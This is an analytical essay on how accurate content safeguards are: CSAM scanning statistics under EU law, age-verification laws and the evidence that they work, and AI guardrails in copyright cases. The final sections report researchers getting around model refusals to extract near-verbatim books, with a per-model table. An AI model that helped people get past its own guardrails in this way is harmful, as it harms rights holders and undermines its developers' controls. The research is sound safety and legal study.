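Meta's figures, like YouTube's dispute statistics, count only the errors that users appealed. In 2023 Meta acted on 3.6 million items, users appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta restored about 11,600 items. If the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta made about 164,000 errors. The real number is probably well below that, because someone falsely accused of sharing child abuse images has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone whose home video lost its advertising revenue, and a guilty user may choose not to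 appeal. Meta did not explain why it restored the items, so the Commission declined to draw conclusions.

The Commission is partly to blame. It did not adopt a standard reporting form until November 25, 2024, more than three years after the law began, and the companies said this was too late for them to use it. The required error figures also covered only false positives, so a company could meet this duty without estimating how much abuse its scanners missed.

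The law required the Commission to consider whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion on users' privacy. In both reviews, the Commission found the data insufficient for a definitive answer but said there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate." It thus counted missing evidence in favor of an exception to privacy, whereas the American filter cases had counted it against a restriction on speech. The Commission did so even though the companies that relied on the exception held most of the missing data.

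### From flagged messages to criminal cases

Nearly all the reports go first to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, which forwards them to police in the countries concerned. In 2022 NCMEC classed 49% of reports as "actionable" and 51% as "informational." The informational group includes real abuse images that lack enough information for an investigation, as well as viral images that many people have already reported, so the 51% is not a count of errors.

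National figures also show a large gap between reports and investigations. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Sweden told the Commission that one police case can combine several reports about the same user, and that "not all reports reflect crimes under Swedish criminal law." Some reports concerned exploitative material that was not criminal under national law. No country in the Commission's reviews stated what share of its reports fell outside the criminal law, so these figures can't show how often scanning leads police to innocent people.

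The records are incomplete even for simpler questions. NCMEC counted about 951,000 reports concerning EU countries in 2024, but the countries recorded about 709,000, with none from Spain or Portugal. Latvia recorded 30, compared with NCMEC's 6,618, because Latvia left out reports that did not lead to criminal proceedings.

The Commission's strongest claim about outcomes is that thousands of children were identified. Many countries could not separate children whom police found through scanning from those they found in other ways. Germany's total of 19,344 for 2024 may include cases with no connection to the internet. Austria did separately count the children it identified from NCMEC's reports, and there were six in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. The number of reports is therefore a very poor guide to the number of children rescued. But counting only identified children leaves out much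 of the benefit of scanning, since police may identify an offender without identifying a child, and removing an image spares its victim from having more people see it.

### What scanning finds

Supporters of scanning have good evidence that it uncovers a great deal of abuse material. Farid testified that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018. The images in those reports came from real crimes, some against infants. Each new copy in circulation harms the victim again, even if it never leads to an arrest.

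Changes in scanning have also been followed by large changes in reporting. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU rose from about 556,000 in 2021 to 1.5 million in 2022. The Commission attributed the increase largely to reduced scanning by companies between January and August 2021, before the temporary law applied. From 2023 to 2024, reports from chat, messaging and e-mail services fell by 59%. NCMEC attributed the overall decline in reports partly to services that had adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages, and had stopped looking for abuse. The abuse itself is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly, and much of it presumably went undetected.

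The case for scanning also includes finding new images. Of the 31 files that LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed in 2021, 25 were new, so matching against known images alone would have missed them. In 2023 Yubo suspended 938 EU accounts for sharing new abuse material and only two for sharing known material. A new image may show a child who is still being abused. Matching, the most accurate tool, therefore misses some of the most urgent cases, which is a reason to develop better classifiers and test them properly.

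The EU exemption lapsed on April 3, 2026, but the lapse may not provide better evidence about scanning. The Parliament had confirmed on March 26 that it would not extend the exemption, after talks with national governments failed, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. But Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat had written that they would keep scanning anyway, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). If they did, comparing the number of reports before and after April 3 would reveal little about what scanning achieves.

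### The rules in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted a new temporary law, which lasts until April 3, 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, so apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. Scanning technologies must be "sufficiently reliable," which the law defines as limiting errors "to the maximum extent possible." Like the duty on Napster to do everything feasible, this sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could comply while using a poor grooming detector if nobody had built a better one.

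The law requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them, but it lets a company report a known image based on the match alone. The error figures support this distinction, but even a small error rate can produce thousands of mistakes. Meta acted on 1.5 million items in the EU in 2024. If human reviewers would reject its matches as often as they rejected Google's, about 8,000 of those items were mistakes.

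In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use a detection tool only if the tool is accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy, which ministers approve on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024 and considered both auditing developers' evidence and testing the tools independently. An audit that examined the test set could catch a claim like Thorn's, but only a test on realistic traffic would measure a tool's precision in use. In 2023 researchers at REPHRAIN, a British academic center, evaluated five government-funded prototypes for encrypted services. They warned that scanning messages before encryption would compromise users' confidentiality, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve.

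The EU's permanent law is still under negotiation. National governments dropped compulsory scanning of all private messages from their position in November 2025, according to an article quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. By late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German cable, according to which at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, described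 this approval as a judge's permission.

Limiting searches to suspects would make any scanner's flags more reliable, because a larger share of the images searched would show abuse. If 1% of a suspect's images showed abuse, a classifier that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would be right in about 89% of its flags. At the rate of abuse images Microsoft found in its traffic, it would be right in about 0.2%. On these numbers, the Parliament could safely allow classifiers for new images in targeted searches. But police often learn whom to suspect only because a company scanned all its users' messages.

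Negotiators planned to meet again on December 8. If they fail to agree, voluntary scanning can continue under the temporary law, and companies must publish their first error figures under it in early 2027.

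## 2023 to 2026: age checks for websites and social media

Age assurance is the general term for checking the age of a person who wants to see content, rather than filtering or scanning the content itself. Methods range from inspecting a passport to estimating age from a photograph. On January 1, 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornography websites to do more than ask visitors their age. By January 2026, 25 states had active age-check laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

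The Texas law, H.B. 1181, became the test case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes the law as covering commercial websites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using government-issued identification or "transactional data," such as job or mortgage records. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors see the material as a result. The law requires "reasonable" methods but, like the federal library filter law of 2000, sets no maximum error rate. A site that used an approved method would apparently owe no penalty for minors who got past it.

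### One law, three burdens of proof

The pornography industry's trade association and several website companies sued. On August 31, 2023, the day before the law was due to take effect, federal trial judge David Ezra blocked it. He relied heavily on the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling on the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) and applied strict scrutiny, so Texas had to prove that no less restrictive alternative would protect children as well. Ezra found that Texas had not proved this, and suggested, among other alternatives, encouraging parents to install filters on their children's devices.

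The Texas law had not yet started, so nobody could have measured what it did. The case for filters also relied on old evidence. The 2004 ruling depended on findings from 1999, when two in five American households had internet access at home, mostly through a desktop or laptop computer. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. Ezra put the cost of age checks at $40,000 or more for every 100,000 visitors, or at least 40 cents each. That figure helps to measure the burden on websites, but not how many minors a check stops.

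In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, lifted Ezra's order. It applied rational-basis review, under which a law survives if a court can conceive of facts that would make it reasonable, so Texas needed no evidence that age checks worked. Judge Higginbotham dissented from this part of the ruling. He argued for strict scrutiny and concluded that Texas had not met its burden under that standard, calling the record "bereft of evidence."

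The Supreme Court upheld the law 6 to 3 on June 27, 2025. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between the two that the lower courts had used. He reasoned that adults have no right to avoid proving their age before seeing material that a state may keep from children, so the law burdened their speech only incidentally.

### "Even assuming" that filters work better

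As alternatives to age checks, the challengers proposed that Texas encourage parents to install filters or require internet providers to block adult content unless a household asked for it. Thomas wrote that the law would stand "even assuming these approaches are equally or more effective," because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method. Texas had to show only that it would protect children less effectively without the law.

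Thomas concluded that Texas had met this test, but he gave no figure for how many minors an age check stops. In 2004 the Court had refused to ask only whether a law did some good on top of existing rules, but the 2025 majority came close to asking only that. This made the older claim that filters were "likely more effective" than a law based on age checks irrelevant, though the majority never rejected it.

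In the opinion, Thomas was fairly open that the need for proof depends on which test the Court applies. He discussed *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 case in which the Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors, even though it doubted that the state's finding about harm was "an accepted scientific fact." Under strict scrutiny, he wrote, the Court "could not have so easily cast that doubt aside." Strict scrutiny would also make it harder for a court to set aside doubts about whether a safeguard works.

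Thomas wanted a more lenient test because applying strict scrutiny to every age check might threaten the ones in shops. Shops have long checked the age of people buying sexual material, and few people think this violates the Constitution. By his count, the Court had only once upheld a law restricting speech after finding that strict scrutiny applied. His argument is about which test suits age checks in general, and it doesn't depend on how well the Texas checks work.

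### What "established" methods establish

The majority relied on other businesses' use of the same methods, rather than on error rates. Online gambling companies, sellers of alcohol and tobacco, and car rental firms all check age with identification or transactional data. Pornography websites had used similar methods for decades. For that point, the Court cited its own 1997 remark that such sites verified age by credit card, and a 1999 finding in the COPA case that users of tens of thousands of sites had sent a copy of a passport or driver's license to a verification service.

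These examples show that companies can run age checks and that many customers will tolerate them. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the law would drive adults away, though Texas boasted that the cost had led one major operator to leave the state. The examples are poor evidence that the checks keep minors out. At the COPA trial, the government's own expert had conceded that payment cards cannot verify age. Some of the Court's examples also involve easier tasks, such as at a car rental desk, where a clerk can compare the photograph on a license with the customer's face. A website that accepts an uploaded license without a similar comparison can't detect a minor using a parent's license.

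The challengers also pointed out that the law exempts search engines and leaves out most social media, where children are likely to come across pornography. Thomas replied that a state may address a problem one part at a time, and that sites with more sexual content are less suitable for children. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a perfect check on every covered site might only slightly reduce how much pornography children see.

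### Justice Kagan and a ruling from Arkansas

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, would have applied strict scrutiny. She thought the Texas law "might well pass" that test, since everyone agreed that its purpose was compelling and that keeping minors away from material online was difficult, and she did not claim that filters work better than age checks. But she objected that the majority let Texas keep its law without finding out whether another method would protect children as well and burden adults less. If one would, she wrote, Texas should have to adopt it or give a good reason for refusing.

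The history of COPA supports her position. The Justice Department paid for Stark's study of filters when it had the burden of proof. After the Texas ruling, a state defending a similar law has much less reason to pay for such a study. The challengers have little reason to pay for one either, because proof that filters work better would not win them the case.

Three months earlier, a federal court struck down an Arkansas law under strict scrutiny, which requires the state to produce evidence. The 2023 law required large social media companies to verify the age of new account holders and to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account. In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, decided on March 31, 2025, Judge Timothy Brooks found no evidence that the law would work.

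The Texas decision does not clearly undermine that ruling. Thomas's argument for lower scrutiny depended on minors having no right to material that is obscene for them, but most social media posts are lawful for readers of any age. He also accepted that a law that burdens fully protected speech faces the same test as one that bans it. American states may therefore still have to show that age checks for social media work, even though courts can uphold age checks for pornography without such proof.

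### Britain's standard and the problem of location

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, pornography sites have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 25, 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, said that a method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. These criteria are sensible and go well beyond whether other industries use the method. But Ofcom set no maximum error rate, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a check was highly effective.

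Within days of the deadline, virtual private networks (VPNs) were among the most downloaded apps in Britain. A VPN routes a person's traffic through another computer, often in another country, so that the person appears to websites to be somewhere else. The downloads show that people reacted to the rule, but not how many of them were children, because adults who don't want to show a pornography site their passports have the same reason to use a VPN.

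A VPN can defeat even a perfectly accurate age check if the site runs the check only where the law requires it. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, tested this on 154 sites by connecting through two commercial VPN services from places that did not require age checks. Only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs. Some sites avoided the problem by checking every visitor's age, regardless of apparent location.

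The test shows that a teenager with little technical knowledge can use a VPN to avoid the age check. It can't show how many do, and an avoidable check, like an imperfect filter, may still prevent some accidental visits by younger children. Blocking VPNs would also affect people who have nothing to do with pornography. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that lawmakers in some places are discussing VPN bans, although employees commonly use VPNs to reach their employers' computer systems.

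### Telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old

Many companies would rather estimate a visitor's age from a photograph than collect identity documents. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Texas law allows this, but unlike most safeguards in this history, the method has been tested independently on a large scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government laboratory, uses millions of photographs of people of known age to test software that developers submit.

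Vendors often quote the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age. One of the better programs in NIST's August 2025 results, made by Regula, had a mean absolute error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs taken at immigration offices. This average doesn't show how often the software greatly overestimates someone's age, which is the mistake that lets a child in. In the NIST presentation *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) therefore calls mean absolute error a generic indicator and recommends error rates for the particular use.

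Because the estimates are imprecise, careful operators set the software's threshold above the legal limit. For a limit of 18, a common choice is to admit anyone who looks at least 25 and ask everyone else for another proof of age. Shops use the same rule for alcohol. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each program would admit people of each age. The table gives the updated results for Regula's program, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

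| Actual age | Admitted at a threshold of 25 | Admitted at a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% |

Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 and 1,000 aged 18 try to enter a site with a threshold of 25. The software wrongly admits 24 of the 17-year-olds, an underblocking rate of 2.4% for that age. It admits only 40 of the 18-year-olds, and the other 960 must show another proof of age. Raising the threshold to 28 cuts the number of 17-year-olds admitted to five, but 992 of the 18-year-olds need a second check.

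The software keeps 17-year-olds out mainly by turning away nearly everyone close to 18. This is a good way to use an imprecise tool, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the second check. If a 17-year-old can pass that check with an older brother's license, the 2.4% figure covers only a small part of the risk.

When Hanaoka and colleagues gave equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, 12.6% of adults needed a second check at an age threshold of 25. Ages 18 to 24 make up 13% of that range, so the extra checks fall almost entirely on young adults.

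Results also depend heavily on which program a site buys. At a threshold of 25, the 33 programs admitted between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds. Results depend on the visitor as well. Regula's program admitted about 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa but 0.3% of men of the same age and region. A law that simply permits "face scans" would cover all of these cases. Performance should continue to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports smaller differences between groups among the newest programs. In NIST's results of May 15, 2026, a program from Dermalog had the lowest false-positive rate at a threshold of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point. That rate can't be compared directly with those in the table without knowing which ages it covers.

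NIST's test also leaves out many of the conditions in which people use age checks at home. Immigration offices take photographs in standard conditions, and Hanaoka and colleagues found more errors on poorer images. They did not test disguises, makeup or people who hold another person's photograph up to the camera. Their figures are therefore good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about a website that uses it.

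### Australia sets the limit at 16

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The government-sponsored Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded in 2025 that age checks could be done privately and effectively in Australia. The regulator, eSafety, drew on the trial when it told companies what it expected of them. But the trial's conclusion that such checks are possible does not establish how often companies will carry them out that way or how often they will make mistakes.

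A generous safety margin is hard to use when the minimum age is 16. If a platform admitted only people who looked at least 23, it would have to ask almost every 16-year-old for further proof, and many of them have no driver's license. If it instead set the threshold at 16, it would make many mistakes in both directions. If estimates followed a bell curve centered on the true age, with a mean absolute error of two years, the software would admit about 42% of children who were six months short of 16 and 21% of those who had just turned 14, and it would turn away about 35% of those who had just turned 17. Real errors can be lopsided, so these figures show only the rough size of the problem.

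Children are more likely to pass an age check if they can retry it. eSafety's March 2026 compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age*, found that some platforms had let children repeat the same check until they passed. NIST's work suggests why this might succeed. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the age estimates varied considerably even while he sat nearly still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If each attempt by a 14-year-old had an independent 21% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because software that estimates a child's age as 12 will probably do so again, but a limit on attempts is an obvious precaution.

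Some platforms had also made these errors more likely by sending messages that encouraged users to take an age check even after they had declared that they were under 16. Accepting those declarations would have led to fewer mistakes, because few adults pretend to be children.

### From 4.7 million accounts to four children in ten

The first published result was eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. It gave preliminary figures for the first half of December, which the companies were legally required to supply. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in it that she was "very pleased" with the figures. By early March the companies had blocked about 310,000 more accounts.

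A count of removed accounts, like Napster's count of blocked files, leaves out whatever the safeguard missed. eSafety explained in March that one child may have several accounts, that some of the removed accounts were inactive, and that the total does not show whether a company complied. The regulator had to ask families to learn how many children still had accounts.

In January and February 2026, eSafety asked parents about the accounts their children had before and after the restrictions began. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a stronger study, designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, that surveyed the same children shortly before or around the start of the restrictions and again in March and April.

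| Measure | Who answered | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child has an account | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | 49.7% | 31.3% | 37% |
| Child has an account | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | The same 803 children | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |

The children's answers are probably closer to the truth. The parents had to remember the earlier situation and may not have known about the later one. In the study of children, the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The two surveys also covered different ages and dates, and some children may have opened new accounts in between. Neither had a comparison group without the restrictions. But the children were a few months older at the second interview, which would normally raise account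 ownership, so the study of children may slightly understate the effect.

The parents' survey also provides something close to an underblocking rate. Among children who had an account on a given platform before the restrictions, the share who still had one was 69% each for Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, 64% for Facebook and 48.5% for YouTube.

News stories often reported how many children still used social media, which is the measure that makes the law look worst. *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (Cornell, 2026) did this, as did *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026), which gives 78% from a survey by the data company Pureprofile. But the law prohibits accounts, and anyone can watch YouTube without one. Children may also look at a parent's or a friend's account. Account ownership is therefore the better measure of whether companies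 complied with the law, although use is the better measure of whether children's lives have changed.

### Most children had never been checked

Far more children have kept their accounts than errors in face analysis alone can explain. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said that the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Children could give more than one reason. If the platforms had checked the same users with software that never made a mistake, it would still have affected fewer than one in five of these children.

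Pureprofile's results support the same conclusion. Only 31% of children said they had ever had their face scanned for an age check. Nearly half of those said they had passed as older than 16. If they remembered correctly, the checks performed very poorly.

The companies' behavior also helps explain why so few Australian children reported using a VPN or getting a parent's help to avoid the restrictions. eSafety noted that most had little need to. The low figure is therefore not evidence that children will accept the restrictions, rather than try to evade them, if platforms begin to check everyone.

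The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of them by mid-2026. In eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, Inman Grant explained that she would have to show that a company had failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still had accounts. This standard protects a company that made an honest effort with imperfect tools. Parliament did not set an acceptable error rate, so a court may have to decide what rate is reasonable.

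### The comparison with drinking ages

When the study of children appeared in July, the government defended the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison has some merit, because a legal limit can change what families consider normal even when many children break it. Teenagers drink despite the law, but few people conclude that shops should sell them alcohol.

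The study offers some early support for this. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed. These opinions changed during a period of heavy publicity, and the changes may fade, but a test of the age-checking software alone would not have detected them.

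The study does not yet show any benefit to children's well-being. About two thirds of the children (65.4%) believed the restrictions had not affected them, and most reported little or no change in their offline activities or well-being. Some activity had moved elsewhere. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the restrictions did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

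These results are too early to justify rejecting age limits. Because 42% of children still had accounts, eSafety concluded that the policy could not yet be tested fairly. It planned to question families again in June and July, in November and December 2026, and a year after that. The wider evaluation also includes smartphone tracking data, which can record what children do online without relying on what they remember or are willing to admit.

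## 2023 to 2026: courts and regulators weigh the guardrails of AI models

Age checks control who may use a service, but companies that offer AI models also have to control what the software writes. They can build a refusal system by training the model to decline certain requests. They can also add one safety classifier that checks each prompt before the model receives it and another that checks each answer before the user sees it. A cruder tool is a list of blocked prompts, which rejects any request containing particular words.

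When a user asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a hit song, the model might refuse because of its training, the input classifier might block the request, or the output classifier might detect the lyrics in the answer. Any of these layers might also block a critic who wants to quote two lines. Testing the model alone can overstate how much the product leaks. If people can download the model and run it without the classifiers, a test of the product reveals little about how it will behave.

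Copyright lawsuits brought these guardrails before judges because language models can memorize parts of their training text, and a user may be able to extract a passage word for word. Developers argue that training is fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. American judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work, and the company must prove the defense. The defense is much weaker if readers can get a book from a chatbot for free, so developers have a strong interest in showing that memorized text does not reach users.

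### The filters in *Bartz*

Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their books. On June 23, 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training on the books was fair use, but he did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated books. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorized the books almost verbatim and could have recited them. By his account, those copies did not reach the public because Anthropic had placed other software between the model and its users to filter both prompts and answers.

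Alsup wrote that this software was there "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users." He took his description of the filters from the authors' own expert and cited no test or error rate to support it. He did not need one, since the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their work. The claim that the filters worked was therefore undisputed but unproven. Alsup still wrote that the record showed "the opposite" of infringing output. An expert's description can show that a filter exists and what it is for, but not that it catches everything.

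On another question, Alsup held missing evidence against Anthropic. The company had resisted disclosing which books it used for training, and it had the burden of proof. He had no similar reason to demand figures for the filters, since neither side pursued the subject.

He found fair use mainly because Anthropic had copied the books to make something very different from a book. But the ruling also depended on the filters. If users had received infringing text, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case." According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), he also relied on the absence of infringing output when he found that training had not displaced demand for the authors' books. So two of the four fair use factors rested partly on filters that nobody in the case had measured.

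Alsup compared the filters to Google's limit on how many snippets of a book one user can see, which keeps people from using its book search to read the book. The comparison makes the filters seem easier to verify than they are. An engineer can confirm that software enforces a fixed rule like the snippet limit, but a filter has to recognize a protected passage, perhaps with a few words changed, and only a test can establish how often it succeeds.

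### Tests by both sides in *Kadrey*

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar suit against Meta by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz. Meta lets the public download its Llama models, so it can't count on every user running them behind a filter. Meta instead trained the models further to stop them from memorizing and repeating certain text, and called these measures "mitigations."

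*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes tests by experts on both sides. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data. No model produced more than 50 tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, from the authors' books. The authors' expert got the model most prone to repetition to produce 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, and she testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. This is better evidence than Alsup had, because the side that stood to gain from a failure looked for one and found little.

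The figure of 50 may partly reflect how the experts tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard measure of memorization that checks whether a model can produce a 50-token passage exactly. If the authors' expert used that measure, 50 tokens was the longest match she could have found, and Llama may have been able to write more. Her testimony about percentages makes this less of a concern.

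Chhabria wrote that the mitigations "appear to have been successful," but the results he described came only from models that already had them. A model that had never memorized a book would pass the same test without any mitigations. This did not affect these authors' claims, since the question was whether anyone could get their text out of Llama, but it matters to other authors who want to know whether the mitigations would protect a book that Llama has memorized.

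Chhabria rejected two of the authors' arguments because of the test results. They had argued that Llama merely repackaged their books and, as the law firm Finnegan explains, that it hurt the market for the books by reproducing parts of them. He found a third argument much more promising, that AI models could flood the market with competing books that copy nobody's sentences. A safeguard against copying would not prevent that. Meta won on this point because the authors had presented almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria limited his ruling to these thirteen authors and warned that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

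### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, about two months after the two rulings. They measured how much of a book each model reproduced, counting only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The table gives the results of one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

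| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude's refusal system blocked the plain request, but once the researchers got around it, the model wrote out nearly the whole book. This supports Alsup's assumption that a model can contain a book almost verbatim. GPT-4.1's safeguards took far more effort to get around, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. The researchers used different settings for each model and caution against using the results to rank the companies by overall risk.

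*Harry Potter* is close to a worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study found Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, though Claude reproduced almost all of two of them. Estimating the risk to an ordinary novelist would require testing a random sample of books.

A small percentage can still be a lot of text. Ten percent of an 80,000-word novel is 8,000 words. Concord Music Group's motion against Anthropic, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), cites a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a fair use defense for copying 300 words of a manuscript of more than 200,000. By that measure, even GPT-4.1's 4% would be a substantial leak.

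The study shows that safeguards of that period could not "ensure" that memorized text stayed inside a model. It doesn't prove that Alsup decided *Bartz* wrongly. Few readers would go to such trouble to get a novel they could borrow from a library, and the researchers used the companies' interface for software developers, where the filters may differ from those in the Claude app.

The earlier study of Llama is harder to reconcile with *Kadrey*. Ahmed and colleagues report that it extracted entire copyrighted books, nearly verbatim, from Llama 3.1 70B, while the experts in court got 50 tokens. One possible reason is that models memorize some books far more thoroughly than others, and the thirteen authors' books may not be among the most memorized. Another is that the study used a version of the model from before it was trained to follow instructions. If Meta added its mitigations during that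 training, they would not protect a book from someone who downloads the earlier version.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, their procedure still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. All four companies have since released newer models, whose safeguards would need separate tests.

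### Munich looks inside the model

In 2025 a Munich court ruled in a lawsuit against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both a model's output and the text memorized inside it can be infringing copies. That reasoning would make output filters much less useful as a defense. The ruling was still under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

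Alsup had started from nearly the same premise, assuming that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the authors' books. He accepted those copies partly because they never reached the public. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a perfect output filter would prevent further copies but would not remove the one inside the model. A developer would therefore have to obtain a license or keep the model from memorizing the work. An examiner checking compliance would have to test the model without its filters.

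Ahmed and colleagues also cite the case as one in which simple prompts were enough to extract the text. The case leaves open how courts should treat text that only a skilled and determined person can extract. A publisher could fairly say that the model contains the book however hard it is to extract. The developer could answer that hardly anyone will read it there, but that is a claim about the safeguard and would need measuring.

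### An agreement to keep the guardrails

The lawsuit that has dealt most directly with AI guardrails began on October 18, 2023, when Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. The case now covers 499 songs. The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction that would, among other things, require Anthropic to maintain its guardrails. Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails and any past failure "would have been a 'bug,' not a 'feature'," according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

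Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended at the hearing that the two sides settle this part of the dispute, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). They did so in December 2024, and Lee approved the agreement on January 2, 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply them consistently to new models. It may change them if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails."

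The publishers did not concede that the guardrails worked. The agreement records only that Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent" infringing output, which is a statement of intent. Anthropic must keep the guardrails' efficacy from materially diminishing, but the agreement gives no underblocking rate against which to judge a decline. This requirement is looser than the one Napster faced, which was to block every listed song before it could reopen.

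The agreement does include a sensible complaints procedure. While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic whenever they find that Claude still produces their lyrics. The company must investigate and explain in writing how and when it will address the problem, or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can also ask Lee to step in quickly. Complaints were a poor way to find errors in library filters and on YouTube because most people never made them. Music publishers have lawyers, a list of songs and a financial reason to keep checking, so they are much more likely to find and report a failure.

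After the parties agreed, Lee no longer had to rule on whether the guardrails were good enough. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) notes that her March 2025 decision to deny the rest of the injunction dealt only with training. Music Business Worldwide reports that she denied it because money could make up for any harm.

### Guardrails as evidence against their owner

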